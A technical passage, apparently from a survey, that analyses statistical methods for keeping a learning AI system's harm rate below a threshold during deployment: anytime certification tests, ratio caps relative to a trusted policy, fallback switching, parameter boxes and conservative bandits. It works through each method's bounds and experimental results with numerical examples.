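The delay grew as predicted, and the number of checks before the first certificate hardly changed. The average final harm rate was below 40% at every check rate, but in some runs the observed rate exceeded the limit before the end, even when the verifier checked every answer. With a language model as the verifier, a 10% check rate reduced the checking time for 2,000 answers from 105 minutes to about 10.

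*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* combines the same two methods, one betting test per cut-off and weighted checks, to decide which questions a model may answer without a long chain of reasoning. The operator sees only part of the resulting loss in quality.

### How far above the threshold the observed rate may go

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the observed harm rate among the N answers released so far never exceeds

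τ + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N, where L = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e).

One δ covers the chance of certifying an unsafe cut-off, and the other covers the chance that safe cut-offs happen to do worse than expected. If safe cut-offs can become less safe between restarts, the bound includes a further allowance for this drift. The extra terms shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers, so withholding answers does not tighten the bound.

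The theorem doesn't give values for c₁ and c₂, but the steps of its proof imply the following limits for τ = δ = 5%:

| Released answers | Highest observed harm rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% |

The bound would therefore allow 20 harmful answers in the first hundred, the kind of early cluster that Khosravi and Huo count as a breach. Such a cluster is extremely unlikely if the cut-off is safe, but the bound does not exclude it because the proof, like Hoeffding's inequality, does not account for how rare harm is. A hospital that needs a tighter early guarantee would have to set the method's threshold below the contractual 5%.

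### How long certification takes

The paper's upper bound on the average number of questions before a safe cut-off passes is

4(ln(1/δ′) + 1) / m²,

where δ′ is the cut-off's share of δ and m is its margin. With 15 cut-offs and δ = 5%, δ′ is 1/600. For a margin of two percentage points, the bound is 4 × 7.4 / 0.0004, or about 74,000 questions. The margin here is an average over all questions, including those whose answers the cut-off would withhold. A cut-off that releases half of the answers, with a 3% harm rate among them, therefore has a margin of only one point, and its bound is about 296,000.

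Khosravi and Huo also prove a lower bound for any test with the same error rate. Both bounds are proportional to ln(1/δ)/m², and on this basis they call the method "rate-optimal". But the constants differ greatly when harm is rare. The next table works out the average time for a cut-off that releases every answer, with a 3% harm rate and a 5% threshold:

| Bound or stake | Answers needed |
|---|---|
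| Lower bound for any test | 1,300 |
| Best constant stake, 0.42 | 1,300 |
| The paper's adaptive stake, about 0.02 | 15,000 |
| Stake assumed in the upper bound, 0.01 | 32,000 |
| Upper bound | 74,000 |

The upper bound is more than 50 times the lower bound because its proof allows for results that vary far more than those of a rare harm. Most of the remaining delay comes from the small stake. At a 5% threshold, a larger stake would make certification about eleven times as fast in this example, although Khosravi and Huo write that only a better score can speed it up.

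In the reported tests, cut-offs took only about 100 to 400 questions to pass again after a restart. Those tests used thresholds of 30% and 40%, which allow much wider margins. With a margin of 20 points, the upper bound falls from 74,000 questions to 740, which is close to the measured delays. Most of the gap between 74,000 and 400 therefore comes from the margin, and the constants account for the rest. A hospital with a 5% threshold cannot expect such short delays, because its margin can never exceed five points. Even if every answer were harmless, certifying a cut-off with the adaptive stake would take about 2,300 answers.

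### Releases lost to caution

While a safe cut-off is waiting for its certificate, the assistant withholds answers that it could have released. Khosravi and Huo limit this loss by comparing the method with an operator who always knows the loosest safe cut-off. If safe cut-offs stay safe, the total loss is, with high probability, at most

Σ 2C₀ ln(2K/δ) / m²,

where K is the number of cut-offs, C₀ = 2,048, and the sum runs over the safe cut-offs. This limit does not grow with time, so the average loss per question approaches zero.

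The figure is far too high to use for planning. For 15 cut-offs, δ = 5% and a margin of two points, each safe cut-off adds 65 million answers, which an assistant that gets 10,000 questions a week would take about 126 years to produce. The sum also adds together the delays of different cut-offs, although the tests run at the same time.

### Results on recorded answers

Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on recorded answers to eight sets of questions. They used six thresholds and ten runs for each combination, or 480 runs in total. Each run went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, and the model did not change. The table shows the share of answers released at four of the thresholds:

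| Subject | Harm rate if all released | τ = 5% | τ = 10% | τ = 20% | τ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 5.0% | 72% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 10.0% | 0 | 56% | 96% | 97% |
| Clinical notes | 21.0% | 0 | 19% | 29% | 99% |
| Biomedical research | 23.9% | 0 | 0 | 64% | 96% |
| Financial tables | 25.7% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 93% |
| Health licensing exam | 26.0% | 0 | 0 | 62% | 95% |
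| US medical exam | 31.5% | 0 | 0 | 39% | 82% |
| Case law | 34.0% | 0 | 0 | 23% | 75% |

The paper reports no violations in any of the 480 runs. At a 5% threshold, however, the method released answers in only one subject, where the model's harm rate was already 5%. Kotte's results also suggest that strict limits often cannot be certified. At targets of 20% or less, the best of the three tests could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

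Khosravi and Huo's main comparison uses one threshold per subject, between 5% and 25%. At these thresholds, the method released 53% of answers on average. Five simpler or continuously adjusting methods exceeded the threshold in every run. Three methods that set a fixed cut-off in advance were safer but withheld every answer in six, three and two of the eight subjects.

The count of violations leaves out the first 500 released answers of each run, which weakens the evidence about early clusters. On the US medical exam with a 20% threshold, Khosravi and Huo shortened the excluded period to 100 answers and still found no violations. The highest observed rate was 14.9%.

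### Results while the model was learning

In five more experiments, the model trained during the test. It answered 100 new questions, trained on its correct answers, then repeated this with the next 100, for a total of 10,300 questions.

| Subject | New questions | τ | Harm rate if all released | Share released | Harm rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 800 | 40% | 51% | 53% | 32% |
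| US medical exam | 2,000 | 25% | 29% | 52% | 20% |
| Health licensing exam | 4,000 | 30% | 29% | 91% | 27% |
| Science | 2,000 | 15% | 19% | 65% | 10% |
| Case law | 1,500 | 35% | 38% | 60% | 29% |

Khosravi and Huo report no violations in 20 runs per subject. They produced these runs by shuffling the recorded answers and going through them five times. Shuffling mixes answers from earlier and later versions of the model, so the runs contain less drift than a real deployment would. The thresholds are also far above the hospital's 5%. On the health licensing exam, the method released no answers at thresholds of 20% or 25%.

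The mathematics result depends on a lenient count of violations. The threshold was 40%, but in at least one run the observed harm rate rose to 57.7% after the excluded first 500 releases. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because they allowed for the extra terms in their bound. The constants in their proof give an allowance of only about eight percentage points at 500 releases, so they must have used a larger one.

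Difficult questions also had a much higher harm rate than easy ones. The method released 88% of the answers to the easiest mathematics problems and only 6% of those to the hardest. Among the released answers, 11% were wrong on the easiest problems and 49% on the hardest. The limit applies to all released answers together, so the low error rate on easy problems offset the high rate on hard ones.

### Adversarial orderings

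Khosravi and Huo also arranged recorded questions in orders meant to mislead their method, such as easy questions first and hard ones later. They tested sixteen combinations of subject, order and threshold, ten times each. Their method had no violations in the 160 runs. The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, which targets a long-run average, had 135, and the best of the three methods with a fixed cut-off had 36.

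In nine of the sixteen cases, however, the method withheld every answer, which contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim that it is the only method they compared that is both safe and "non-refusing" in every case. Eight of the sixteen cases used the US medical exam with a threshold of 5% or 10%, at which the method had also released nothing in the ordinary order. Withholding every answer is right if no cut-off is safe, but it leaves patients without answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* therefore certifies the harm rate together with a measure of usefulness that penalizes each withheld answer.

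### Updates only between answers

The guarantee requires the operator to fix the model and its score before seeing the result for the current answer, so that result can affect only later versions. Khosravi and Huo meet this condition by storing past results in a buffer and using them for the next update. They warn against certifying the model afterwards with a score from an earlier version, because each update changes both the score and its relation to harm. If training changes the model in the middle of a batch of answers, they recommend a version of the method with restarts.

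### Harm that rises with the score

The second assumption is that the harm rate among released answers never falls as the cut-off becomes looser. Without it, a cut-off could be unsafe even when a looser one is safe. Khosravi and Huo enforce the assumption with isotonic calibration, which uses labelled examples to turn the score into an estimate of risk that never decreases as the score rises. They do this once, before deployment, so later training can break the assumption, for example if the model learns an outdated dosage and repeats it in all five of its answers.

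They recommend monitoring the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. A sustained rise of more than 20% is an early sign that a certified cut-off may no longer be safe. In the live mathematics experiment, the score fell slightly from 0.188 to 0.177, which is an improvement.

### Cut-offs that stay safe

The basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate, so it is valid only if a safe cut-off stays safe. This assumption also matters before certification, because a cut-off can build up wealth while the model is good and reach the required level just after an update has made the model worse. In the live mathematics experiment, the share of correct answers varied between 40% and 56% across versions of the model, and the estimated loosest safe cut-off fell three times in eight rounds of training. Khosravi and Huo consider these falls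 small enough for their theory.

To handle larger falls, the second version restarts at times the operator sets in advance. Each restart withdraws all certificates and resets every wealth to 1. The method divides δ among the periods, giving period j a share proportional to 1/j². For 15 cut-offs and δ = 5%, the wealth needed for a certificate is about 490 in the first period and 49,000 in the tenth. Certification takes about 1.7 times as long in the tenth period as in the first, because the time depends on the logarithm of the required wealth.

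Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 questions under moderate change, and every 200 to 500 if training changes the model quickly. They estimate that a new certificate takes 100 to 400 questions, so an assistant that restarts every 500 would withhold all its answers 20% to 80% of the time. With a 5% threshold and their adaptive stake, it would never release anything, because a certificate would take about 2,200 answers even with no errors, which is longer than any of the suggested periods. Dividing the margin by τ(1 − τ) when setting the stake, while keeping their cap, would reduce this to about 240 answers.

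An operator could restart less often and watch for signs of trouble. One of the paper's diagnostics compares the observed harm rate since the start with the limit from the safety bound, but it can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose the assistant releases 5,000 answers with a 1% harm rate, and an update then raises the rate to 8%. With the limits calculated above for a 5% threshold, the alarm would come only after about 17,000 further answers, about 500 more of them harmful than the threshold allows. The low early rate offsets the later rise in the average, just as safe periods cancel unsafe ones in the simple sum of harm. A hospital that updates its model weekly could avoid this by restarting at each update, but it would then have to withhold answers until a cut-off passes again.

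## Keeping the new policy close to a trusted one

The hospital in the previous section had to withhold answers after every restart because the test treated the updated model as an unknown. But the operator, who has both versions of the model, can calculate exactly how likely each is to give a particular answer. If the new version is never much more likely than the old one to give any answer, the operator can use the old version's record to put an upper limit on the harm the new one can cause.

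### What a cap on the probability ratio guarantees

Suppose that in every situation, the new policy takes each action with at most c times the trusted policy's probability. No importance weight then exceeds c, and the new policy's harm rate is

Σₐ π(a) · h(a) ≤ c · Σₐ π₀(a) · h(a) = c · h₀.

If the trusted policy's harm rate is 1% and the threshold is 5%, capping the new policy's probability of each action at 5 times the trusted policy's keeps the new policy within the threshold. This holds whatever the harm rates of the individual actions are, and it requires no data from the new policy.

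The same inequality holds for every other outcome, including harms nobody has thought to measure. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million answers, the capped policy causes at most five in a million. The inequality also holds for each group of users. If the trusted policy's harm rate for children is 2%, the capped policy's is at most 10%, and the operator can lower that limit to 5% by using a cap of 2.5 on children's questions.

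A cap stops the new policy from favouring an action too much but still lets it drop an action altogether, so an operator who needs an exploration floor has to add one separately.

### Finding the cap from records

A cap of 5 allows for the worst case, in which the new policy favours exactly those actions that cause the trusted policy's harm. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Drew Prinster and colleagues, uses the trusted policy's records to find out how far the new policy can go. It needs to know only that the trusted policy's harm rate is at most τ. The method has four steps:

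1. The trusted policy runs for a while, and the operator records its actions and their outcomes. One part of the records trains the new policy. The other part, the calibration records, is for choosing the cap.
2. For a given cap c, the method replaces each action's probability with the smaller of π(a) and c · π₀(a). It then divides by the sum of these numbers, ψ, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.
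3. It estimates the clipped policy's harm rate by weighting the calibration records. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary harmful record with the largest weight that the next answer could have.
4. It starts with the smallest cap, at which the clipped policy is the trusted policy, and raises the cap until the estimate exceeds τ. It keeps the last cap before that point.

Take three actions, A, B and C. The trusted policy chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the new policy 10%, 30% and 60%. At a cap of 2, the new policy may give C at most 20%. The clipped numbers are 10%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 60%, so the method divides each by 0.6. The last two columns of the table give the harm rate if one action is harmful 10% of the time and the other two never are:

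| Cap | A | B | C | Harm rate if C is the harmful action | Harm rate if B is the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (trusted policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 6 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

With a cap of c = 2, action C is 3.3 times as likely as under the trusted policy, because dividing by ψ = 0.6 raises every ratio. The limit on the ratio is therefore c/ψ, not c.

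In the last column, both original policies have a harm rate of 3%, but the clipped policy halfway between them reaches 6%. Clipping removes probability from A and C, the actions on which the policies disagree, and the division then increases the probability of B. Choosing one of the two policies at random for each question can't cause such an increase in harm, because the resulting harm rate always lies between those of the two policies.

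The search therefore cannot assume that a smaller cap is always safer. An operator who took the largest cap that passed would tend to pick one whose estimate was lucky, as with the hundred candidate models earlier. Stopping at the first failure is more cautious, but if B is the harmful action, the search stops near 0.5 and never reaches the new policy, even though that policy would have been safe.

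Step 3 makes the cap depend on the amount of data. Write wᵢ for the weight of record i, Yᵢ = 1 if its outcome was harmful and 0 if not, and w* for the largest possible weight of the next answer. The adjusted harm rate is

(Σ wᵢYᵢ + w*) / (Σ wᵢ + w*).

Suppose C is the harmful action and 1,000 records contain 600, 300 and 100 uses of the three actions, with ten harmful outcomes. The adjusted harm rate is 4.7% at a cap of 3 and 5.5% at a cap of 4, so a search over whole numbers selects 3. With 100 records in the same proportions, the rate is 3.9% at a cap of 1 and 6.5% at a cap of 2, so the search selects 1. An operator who knew that the trusted policy's harm rate was exactly 1% could have used a cap of 4 without any records, because no action's ratio would exceed 5 at that cap.

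Even if no harmful outcomes have occurred, the operator needs a minimum number of records. The adjusted rate is then about w*/(n + w*), so for τ = 5% the operator needs about 19 records for each unit of weight. If the trusted policy takes an action 5% of the time and the new one always takes it, the weight is 20 and the operator needs 380 records, about 19 of them with that action. Those 19 are fewer than the 59 harmless trials the pre-deployment test required, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over repeated deployments.

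### Drawing answers from the clipped policy

A language model can give so many different answers that nobody can add up their probabilities to find ψ exactly. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The new policy drafts an answer, and the system keeps the draft with probability

min(1, c · π₀(a)/π(a)).

If the system rejects a draft, it draws another. In the example with a cap of 2, it keeps every draft of A or B and one in three drafts of C. That is 60% of drafts overall, so each released answer takes about 1.7 drafts on average. The system can instead draw drafts from the trusted policy and keep each with probability min(1, π(a)/(c · π₀(a))). This accepts a share ψ/c of drafts rather than ψ, so it needs fewer drafts per answer when the cap c is below 1.

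The operator can change the threshold without retraining either model. If a candidate policy is too harmful, this method can move it closer to the trusted policy until it is acceptable, whereas a pre-deployment gate can only accept or reject it.

### The guarantee and its approximations

Prinster and colleagues prove that, if the weights are exact, the expected harm rate of the deployed policy is at most

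τ + K · s.

Here s measures *stability*, the average distance the chosen cap moves when one calibration record changes. K measures *smoothness*, the fastest rate at which any weight changes with the cap. If replacing one record moves the cap by 0.01 on average and no weight changes by more than 2 per unit of cap, the limit is 7% instead of 5%. An operator who knows K can compensate by running the search with a lower threshold.

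The method grew out of *generalised conformal risk control*, which sets any adjustable parameter by the same search from safest to boldest. Prinster and colleagues show that this general version can exceed its target, so the extra term is not just an artefact of the proof. They construct three cases, and the operator calibrates on two and deploys on the third. Whichever case is left out, the search picks the setting that is worst for it, and with a 5% target the expected loss is 7.5%. Smoothness in the general version concerns how harm changes with the setting, which the operator does not know, but with clipping it concerns only the policies' probabilities, which the operator can calculate.

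The implementation does not compute the exact weights. It makes three approximations:

- The exact weight of a record involves every order in which the records could have arisen. The implementation treats all past policies as a single mixture instead.
- It takes w* to be the largest weight in a sample of answers. A rare answer outside the sample could have a larger one.
- It estimates ψ from a sample of the new policy's answers.

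The theorem does not cover the errors these introduce. It also assumes the mix of questions stays the same, so the calibration has to be redone if the users change over time.

### Three experiments

The medical experiment tested only generalised conformal risk control and did not clip any policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered several thousand health questions, and another model had split the answers into single claims. The method set a threshold on the model's confidence in each claim and removed the claims below it. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. For targets between 0.5% and 10%, the method kept this share at or below the target, and it retained at least as many true claims as two earlier methods. A language model had labelled claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the results depend on the accuracy of those labels.

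The second experiment did use clipping. A learner chose which data points to label next in three prediction tasks, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It tended to favor unusual points, many of which the researchers had marked as infeasible, as a stand-in for harm. Clipping kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% threshold while the predictions improved, in some cases beyond what the learner achieved without any limit. Each run started from only 48 points, about ten of which were calibration records. With ten records, the largest weight allowed is about 2.5, even if none of them was infeasible.

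In the third experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The researchers retrained the model for ten rounds with a method known to produce many infeasible designs. Without clipping, the share of infeasible designs rose to nearly 80%. With clipping, the operator could control this share by setting the threshold, and thresholds above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

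These gains are encouraging for design work, where an infeasible sequence wastes one test. But they provide little evidence about performance under a 5% threshold on harm to people, because the best results came when more than half of the outputs were allowed to fail.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that takes many actions in a row can depart from the trusted policy a little at every step, and the departures multiply. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give a bound for this case. An episode counts as harmful if the agent breaks a safety rule at any point. The probability of a particular episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment is the same for both policies, so a cap of cₜ at step t makes any episode at most c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T times as likely. Adding up all the harmful episodes gives

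P(harm under the new policy) ≤ P(harm under the trusted policy) × c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T.

The product grows quickly:

| Steps | Cap at each step | Multiplier | Limit if 1% of trusted episodes are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 21 | 1.08 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 117 | none |
| 100 | 1.1 | 13,800 | none |

Staying within a fivefold increase allows a per-step cap of 1.17 for ten steps, 1.016 for a hundred and 1.0016 for a thousand. With a cap of c, the new policy must agree with the trusted one on at least 1/c of its choices at each step, so at 1.016 the two can differ on only about 1.6% of them. The cap can also vary between steps. If only one decision in the task matters, the operator can allow a ratio of 5 there and follow the trusted policy everywhere else.

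Cloete and colleagues first estimate how often the trusted policy causes harm. If all N episodes are harmless, they use the same calculation as the 59-trial test. If some are harmful, they use the corresponding binomial formula. They then train the new policy for speed or some other reward. Before each action, their method replaces the new policy with the nearest one that respects the cap. The operator knows the bound before training begins, and it covers training as well as the final policy. It can also cover a change in the environment, if the operator can limit how much more likely the change makes each outcome.

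The method assumes that policies draw each action, such as a steering angle, from a bell curve with a mean and a spread. If the new policy had a larger spread than the trusted one, it would make extreme actions more likely than the trusted policy does, by a ratio that grows without limit in the tails. The new policy must therefore have a smaller spread, which makes it less exploratory. The trusted policy has to be fairly exploratory to leave the new one room to change. With the ratio capped at 1.12, the mean of a single action can move by only about 11% of the trusted policy's standard deviation.

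The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. An episode counted as harmful if the robot entered the hazard or ran out of time. To keep the bound useful, the researchers made the robot act only a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21. From about 10,000 episodes, they calculated that at most 0.9% of the trusted policy's episodes were harmful.

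As the cap rose from 1 to about 1.25, the theoretical bound rose from 0.9% to 100%. Over the same range, upper bounds calculated from 1,000 test episodes at each cap stayed near 2.5%, so the actual rate of harm was probably lower. The theoretical bound is so pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which the new policy uses its whole allowance at every step to make harmful episodes more likely. A policy that learns a shorter path around the hazard doesn't use its allowance that way.

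The bound's pessimism limits performance. At a cap of 1.12, where the bound is about 10%, successful episodes shortened by only 2.1%, from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At a cap of 100, the policy trained under the cap needed about 12 steps, and the upper bound from its test episodes was still near 2.5%. Another policy, trained beforehand without regard for the hazard, was faster at 11.3 steps but caused far more harm at that cap. An operator who relies on tests could accept the policy trained under the cap of 100, but would have to run it before knowing it was safe.

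### Switching to a safer fallback in risky cases

The operator can also keep the preferred policy in most situations and switch to a fallback only where the preferred policy is most likely to do harm. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the fewest switches that meet a harm threshold. It estimates how much switching would reduce the probability of harm in each situation, and switches when that estimate reaches a cut-off.

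Suppose the new model has a harm rate of 44% on a tenth of questions and 4% on the rest, or 8% overall, while the trusted policy has a harm rate of 1% on every question. An operator who switches at random must send 43% of questions to the trusted policy to bring the overall harm rate down to 5%. If an accurate score identifies the risky questions, the operator needs to switch on only 7%, because each switch on a risky question lowers the chance of harm by 43 percentage points.

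To set the cut-off, the method takes n labelled cases and calculates, for each possible cut-off,

(number of harmful outcomes + 1) / (n + 1).

It picks the cut-off with the fewest switches among those where this figure is at most τ. If the fallback can never cause harm, the average harm rate is at most τ, and a poor score can only lead to unnecessary switches. A refusal may count as such a fallback, but the trusted policy does not, because it sometimes causes harm where the new model would not, so more switching may raise the harm rate. When the trusted policy is the fallback, Joshi and colleagues prove that the average exceeds τ by at most a constant times ln(n)/n. For 10,000 cases, ln(n)/n is 0.09%, but the constant depends on the data. The proof also requires that switching helps on average at every score.

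In a test on chest X-rays, the system chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. When only the most serious errors counted as harm, further tests were always safe. The original policy made such errors in 4% of cases, and the method reached a 2% target by ordering further tests in 6% of cases. With a broader definition of harm, no action was always safe. Under this definition, the method reduced harm from 18% to 10% by changing 9% of decisions, while random switching had to change 22% to do the same.

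In another test, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions and passed some to a larger, slower one. With a 30% limit on wrong answers, the method sent 48% of questions to the larger model, compared with 63% for random switching, and used 19% less computation. The larger model was wrong 23% of the time, so no cut-off could have met a 5% limit.

The labelled cases must show what would have happened under either policy. This is easy with X-rays or exam questions, where the correct answer determines whether any action is harmful, but the assistant's operator would have to inspect drafts from both models for the same question. The method also considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each situation. The exploration floor is therefore zero, and the system's own records cannot show later whether the rejected action has become safer.

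### Limiting how far the model's parameters may move

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, place the limit on the numbers inside the neural network. They address a model that has learned to do one task safely and might forget how while it learns another. The method works as follows:

1. List every situation in the original task where some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there.
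2. Find a large box around the trusted model's parameters in which the model always prefers a safe action. To check a box, a program calculates the range of outputs that the network could produce if each parameter could lie anywhere in its interval.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient-based method, and after every update move each parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

Every model in the box then picks a safe action in every listed situation. This certificate has no probability of error, but it depends on strong assumptions: the number of situations is finite, the operator knows which actions are unsafe in each, and the model always takes its most probable action.

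The last assumption rules out ordinary exploration. The check in step 2 requires the safe actions to have a total probability above M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed situation. If M is 2, the total must exceed two thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one third and every unsafe action has less, so the most probable action is safe. But a model that samples from its own probabilities could still take an unsafe action almost a third of the time. To guarantee a minimum level of safety, an operator could restrict the random choices to actions on the safe list.

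Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and the holes move between the first task and the second. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Training on the second task | Safe episodes on the first task | Success on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
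| Certified box | 100% | 100% |

On the largest lake, with 64 squares, the box slightly reduced success on the second task. The certificate covers only the first task, so the agent may fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. It also does not guarantee that the box contains a model that can do the second task. The output ranges become less precise in deeper networks, which shrinks the box. A language model also has far too many possible inputs to list.

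### Behaviour that the trusted policy almost never shows

All these methods depend on what the operator already knows about a trusted policy or a list of safe actions. For example, if the trusted policy recommends a treatment in one answer out of 10,000, a ratio cap of 5 lets the new policy recommend it in at most one out of 2,000, even if it is the best treatment available. If the trusted policy never recommends the treatment, the new policy can't recommend it either.

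More records help only slowly. Suppose the operator wants the new policy to recommend this treatment in 10% of answers. The importance weight is then 1,000, so the search in Conformal Policy Control would need about 19,000 records with no harmful outcomes. Only about two of those records would contain the treatment.

A trusted language model may almost never give a particular answer, even an ordinary one, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer 10% more probability than the trusted model does, the whole answer becomes 190 million times as likely. Capping the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole answer at 5 allows an average increase of only 0.8% per token. A change in style could use up that allowance without making the answer any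 more harmful.

Random mixing allows more completely new behaviour than a ratio cap does. In the running example, it lets about 4% of questions go to an unknown model, whereas a ratio cap allows none. The two methods can work in sequence. The mixture of 96% trusted answers and 4% new ones stays within the threshold even if every new answer is harmful, so it can serve as the next trusted policy. A policy that always uses the new model then has a weight of 25 relative to this mixture. The search could reach that policy after about 475 records if the roughly 19 new answers among them are all harmless. Users have to receive those answers before the search can count them as harmless, unless an inspector can recognise the harm in a draft.

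## What safety during learning costs in reward

Caps, gates and cautious mixtures all make a learner use a better policy less often than the operator would choose if that policy's harm rate were known. Researchers measure the lost reward as *regret*, the reward the best permitted policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. In a *bandit problem*, a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and observes only that action's reward. The goal is to maximize total reward without knowing the actions' average rewards in advance.

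### The price of a constant exploration probability

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability p, the learner explores by picking one of the K actions at random, so the exploration floor is ε = p/K. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest average reward in its exploratory trials.

Exploring costs at most 1 per exploratory round, or pT in total. Poor estimates also cost reward. After t rounds, each action has had about pt/K exploratory trials, so its average is off by about √(K/(pt)). The learner prefers a worse action only if such errors hide the difference, so it loses roughly this amount per round. Over T rounds, the losses add up to 2√(KT/p). The total,

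pT + 2√(KT/p),

is smallest at p = (K/T)^(1/3), where it equals 3K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten actions and a million rounds, the formula gives:

| Exploration probability p | Floor ε for each action | Loss from exploring | Loss from poor estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 200,000 | 201,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 63,000 | 73,000 |
| 2.2% | 0.22% | 22,000 | 43,000 | 65,000 |
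| 10% | 1% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |

The best floor p shrinks as T grows. An operator who keeps a permanent floor to detect drift gives up the same amount of reward in every round.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound that keeps the exploration probability explicit. Without constants and logarithms, and with correctly recorded feedback, its main terms are

K/p + √(KT/p) + pT + √T.

The first term of the bound is the reward lost during a start-up period, when the learner has tried each action too few times to make useful estimates. The last term comes from learning how much reward a unit of each scarce resource is worth. False records add a term proportional to K/p, because a learner that explores rarely has few correct records to outweigh them. The bound also includes a term proportional to δT for the case where the confidence intervals fail. At δ = 5%, this term alone is at least 50,000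 over a million rounds, so the operator needs a much smaller δ.

The constraints in this work are budgets for resources such as money. Before each round, the learner checks that at least one unit of every resource remains, and it stops permanently if not. If each harmful answer used one unit, a budget of 50,000 would keep the harm rate over a million answers to at most 5%. The recorded total can never exceed the budget, but the rule allows the harm to come early.

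Wang and colleagues note that no lower bound shows that their rates are the best possible. Much of the T^(2/3) loss arises because the learner ignores everything it sees outside exploratory rounds. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms use all their data and always take the action with the highest plausible reward. Their regret is of order √(KT), apart from logarithms, which is about 3,200 in the example. But they choose without randomness, so their exploration floor is zero and importance weights can't be computed from their records. Adding random exploration to a UCB algorithm adds at most pT to the regret. With p = 0.32%, that is another 3,200, far less than 65,000. But the floor for each action is then only 0.03%, so a single harmful outcome can get an importance weight of about 3,200.

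### Exploring only with a surplus

None of these regret bounds prevents a learner from doing badly at the start. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The paper's learner explores only when it has earned enough above the required minimum to cover the worst result.

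To apply this to harm, let a harmless answer earn 1 and a harmful one 0. The trusted policy earns 0.99 per answer on average, and a 5% threshold requires 0.95. Each trusted answer therefore adds 0.04 to the surplus, which is the trusted policy's margin, m. Before each answer, the algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes these steps:

1. It computes upper and lower confidence bounds on the average reward of every action.
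2. It selects the action with the highest upper bound.
3. It works out the surplus that would remain after taking this action, counting every untrusted answer so far, and the next one, at its lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the trusted policy.

An untried model has a lower bound of zero, so trying it once could use up 0.95 of the surplus. The learner must therefore give 24 trusted answers before trying it, which matches the earlier limit of one question in 25 for a completely unknown model.

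As the lower bound rises, each trial uses less of the surplus. Suppose the new model's harm rate is 0.5%, half that of the trusted policy. The next table uses the simplest confidence intervals in the paper, with δ = 5%, and assumes that the observed rates equal the true ones. It shows how many answers the learner gives with the trusted policy before it can use the new model permanently:

| Threshold τ | Margin m | Trusted answers needed | Extra harmful answers as a result |
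|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 8,300 | 42 |
| 3% | 2 points | 34,000 | 170 |
| 2% | 1 point | 124,000 | 620 |

The last column is the regret. It is small because the trusted policy is nearly as good as the new one, so using it too often loses little reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint at every moment, and its regret is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/m,

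where L is a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the price of safety. Because the second term hardly grows with time, safety becomes cheap over a long deployment. A naive method, BudgetFirst, uses the trusted policy until the surplus covers everything an unconstrained learner could lose, and then learns freely. If that loss could reach 5,000, the method needs 125,000 trusted answers before its first experiment. The constraint multiplies BudgetFirst's worst-case regret by about 1/m, or 25 here, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term.

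Wu and colleagues also prove that this added cost is close to unavoidable. For any algorithm that meets the constraint, some set of rewards makes its expected regret at least

max( K/(51.5m), √(KT)/7.2 ).

With ten actions, a four-point margin and a million rounds, the safety part of the lower bound is about 5 and the learning part about 440. These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof assumes rewards with a variance of one, which is much noisier than rare harm. The bound applies even to an algorithm that must meet the constraint only at the end of the run. In the paper's experiments, such an algorithm had low regret but broke the constraint early on.

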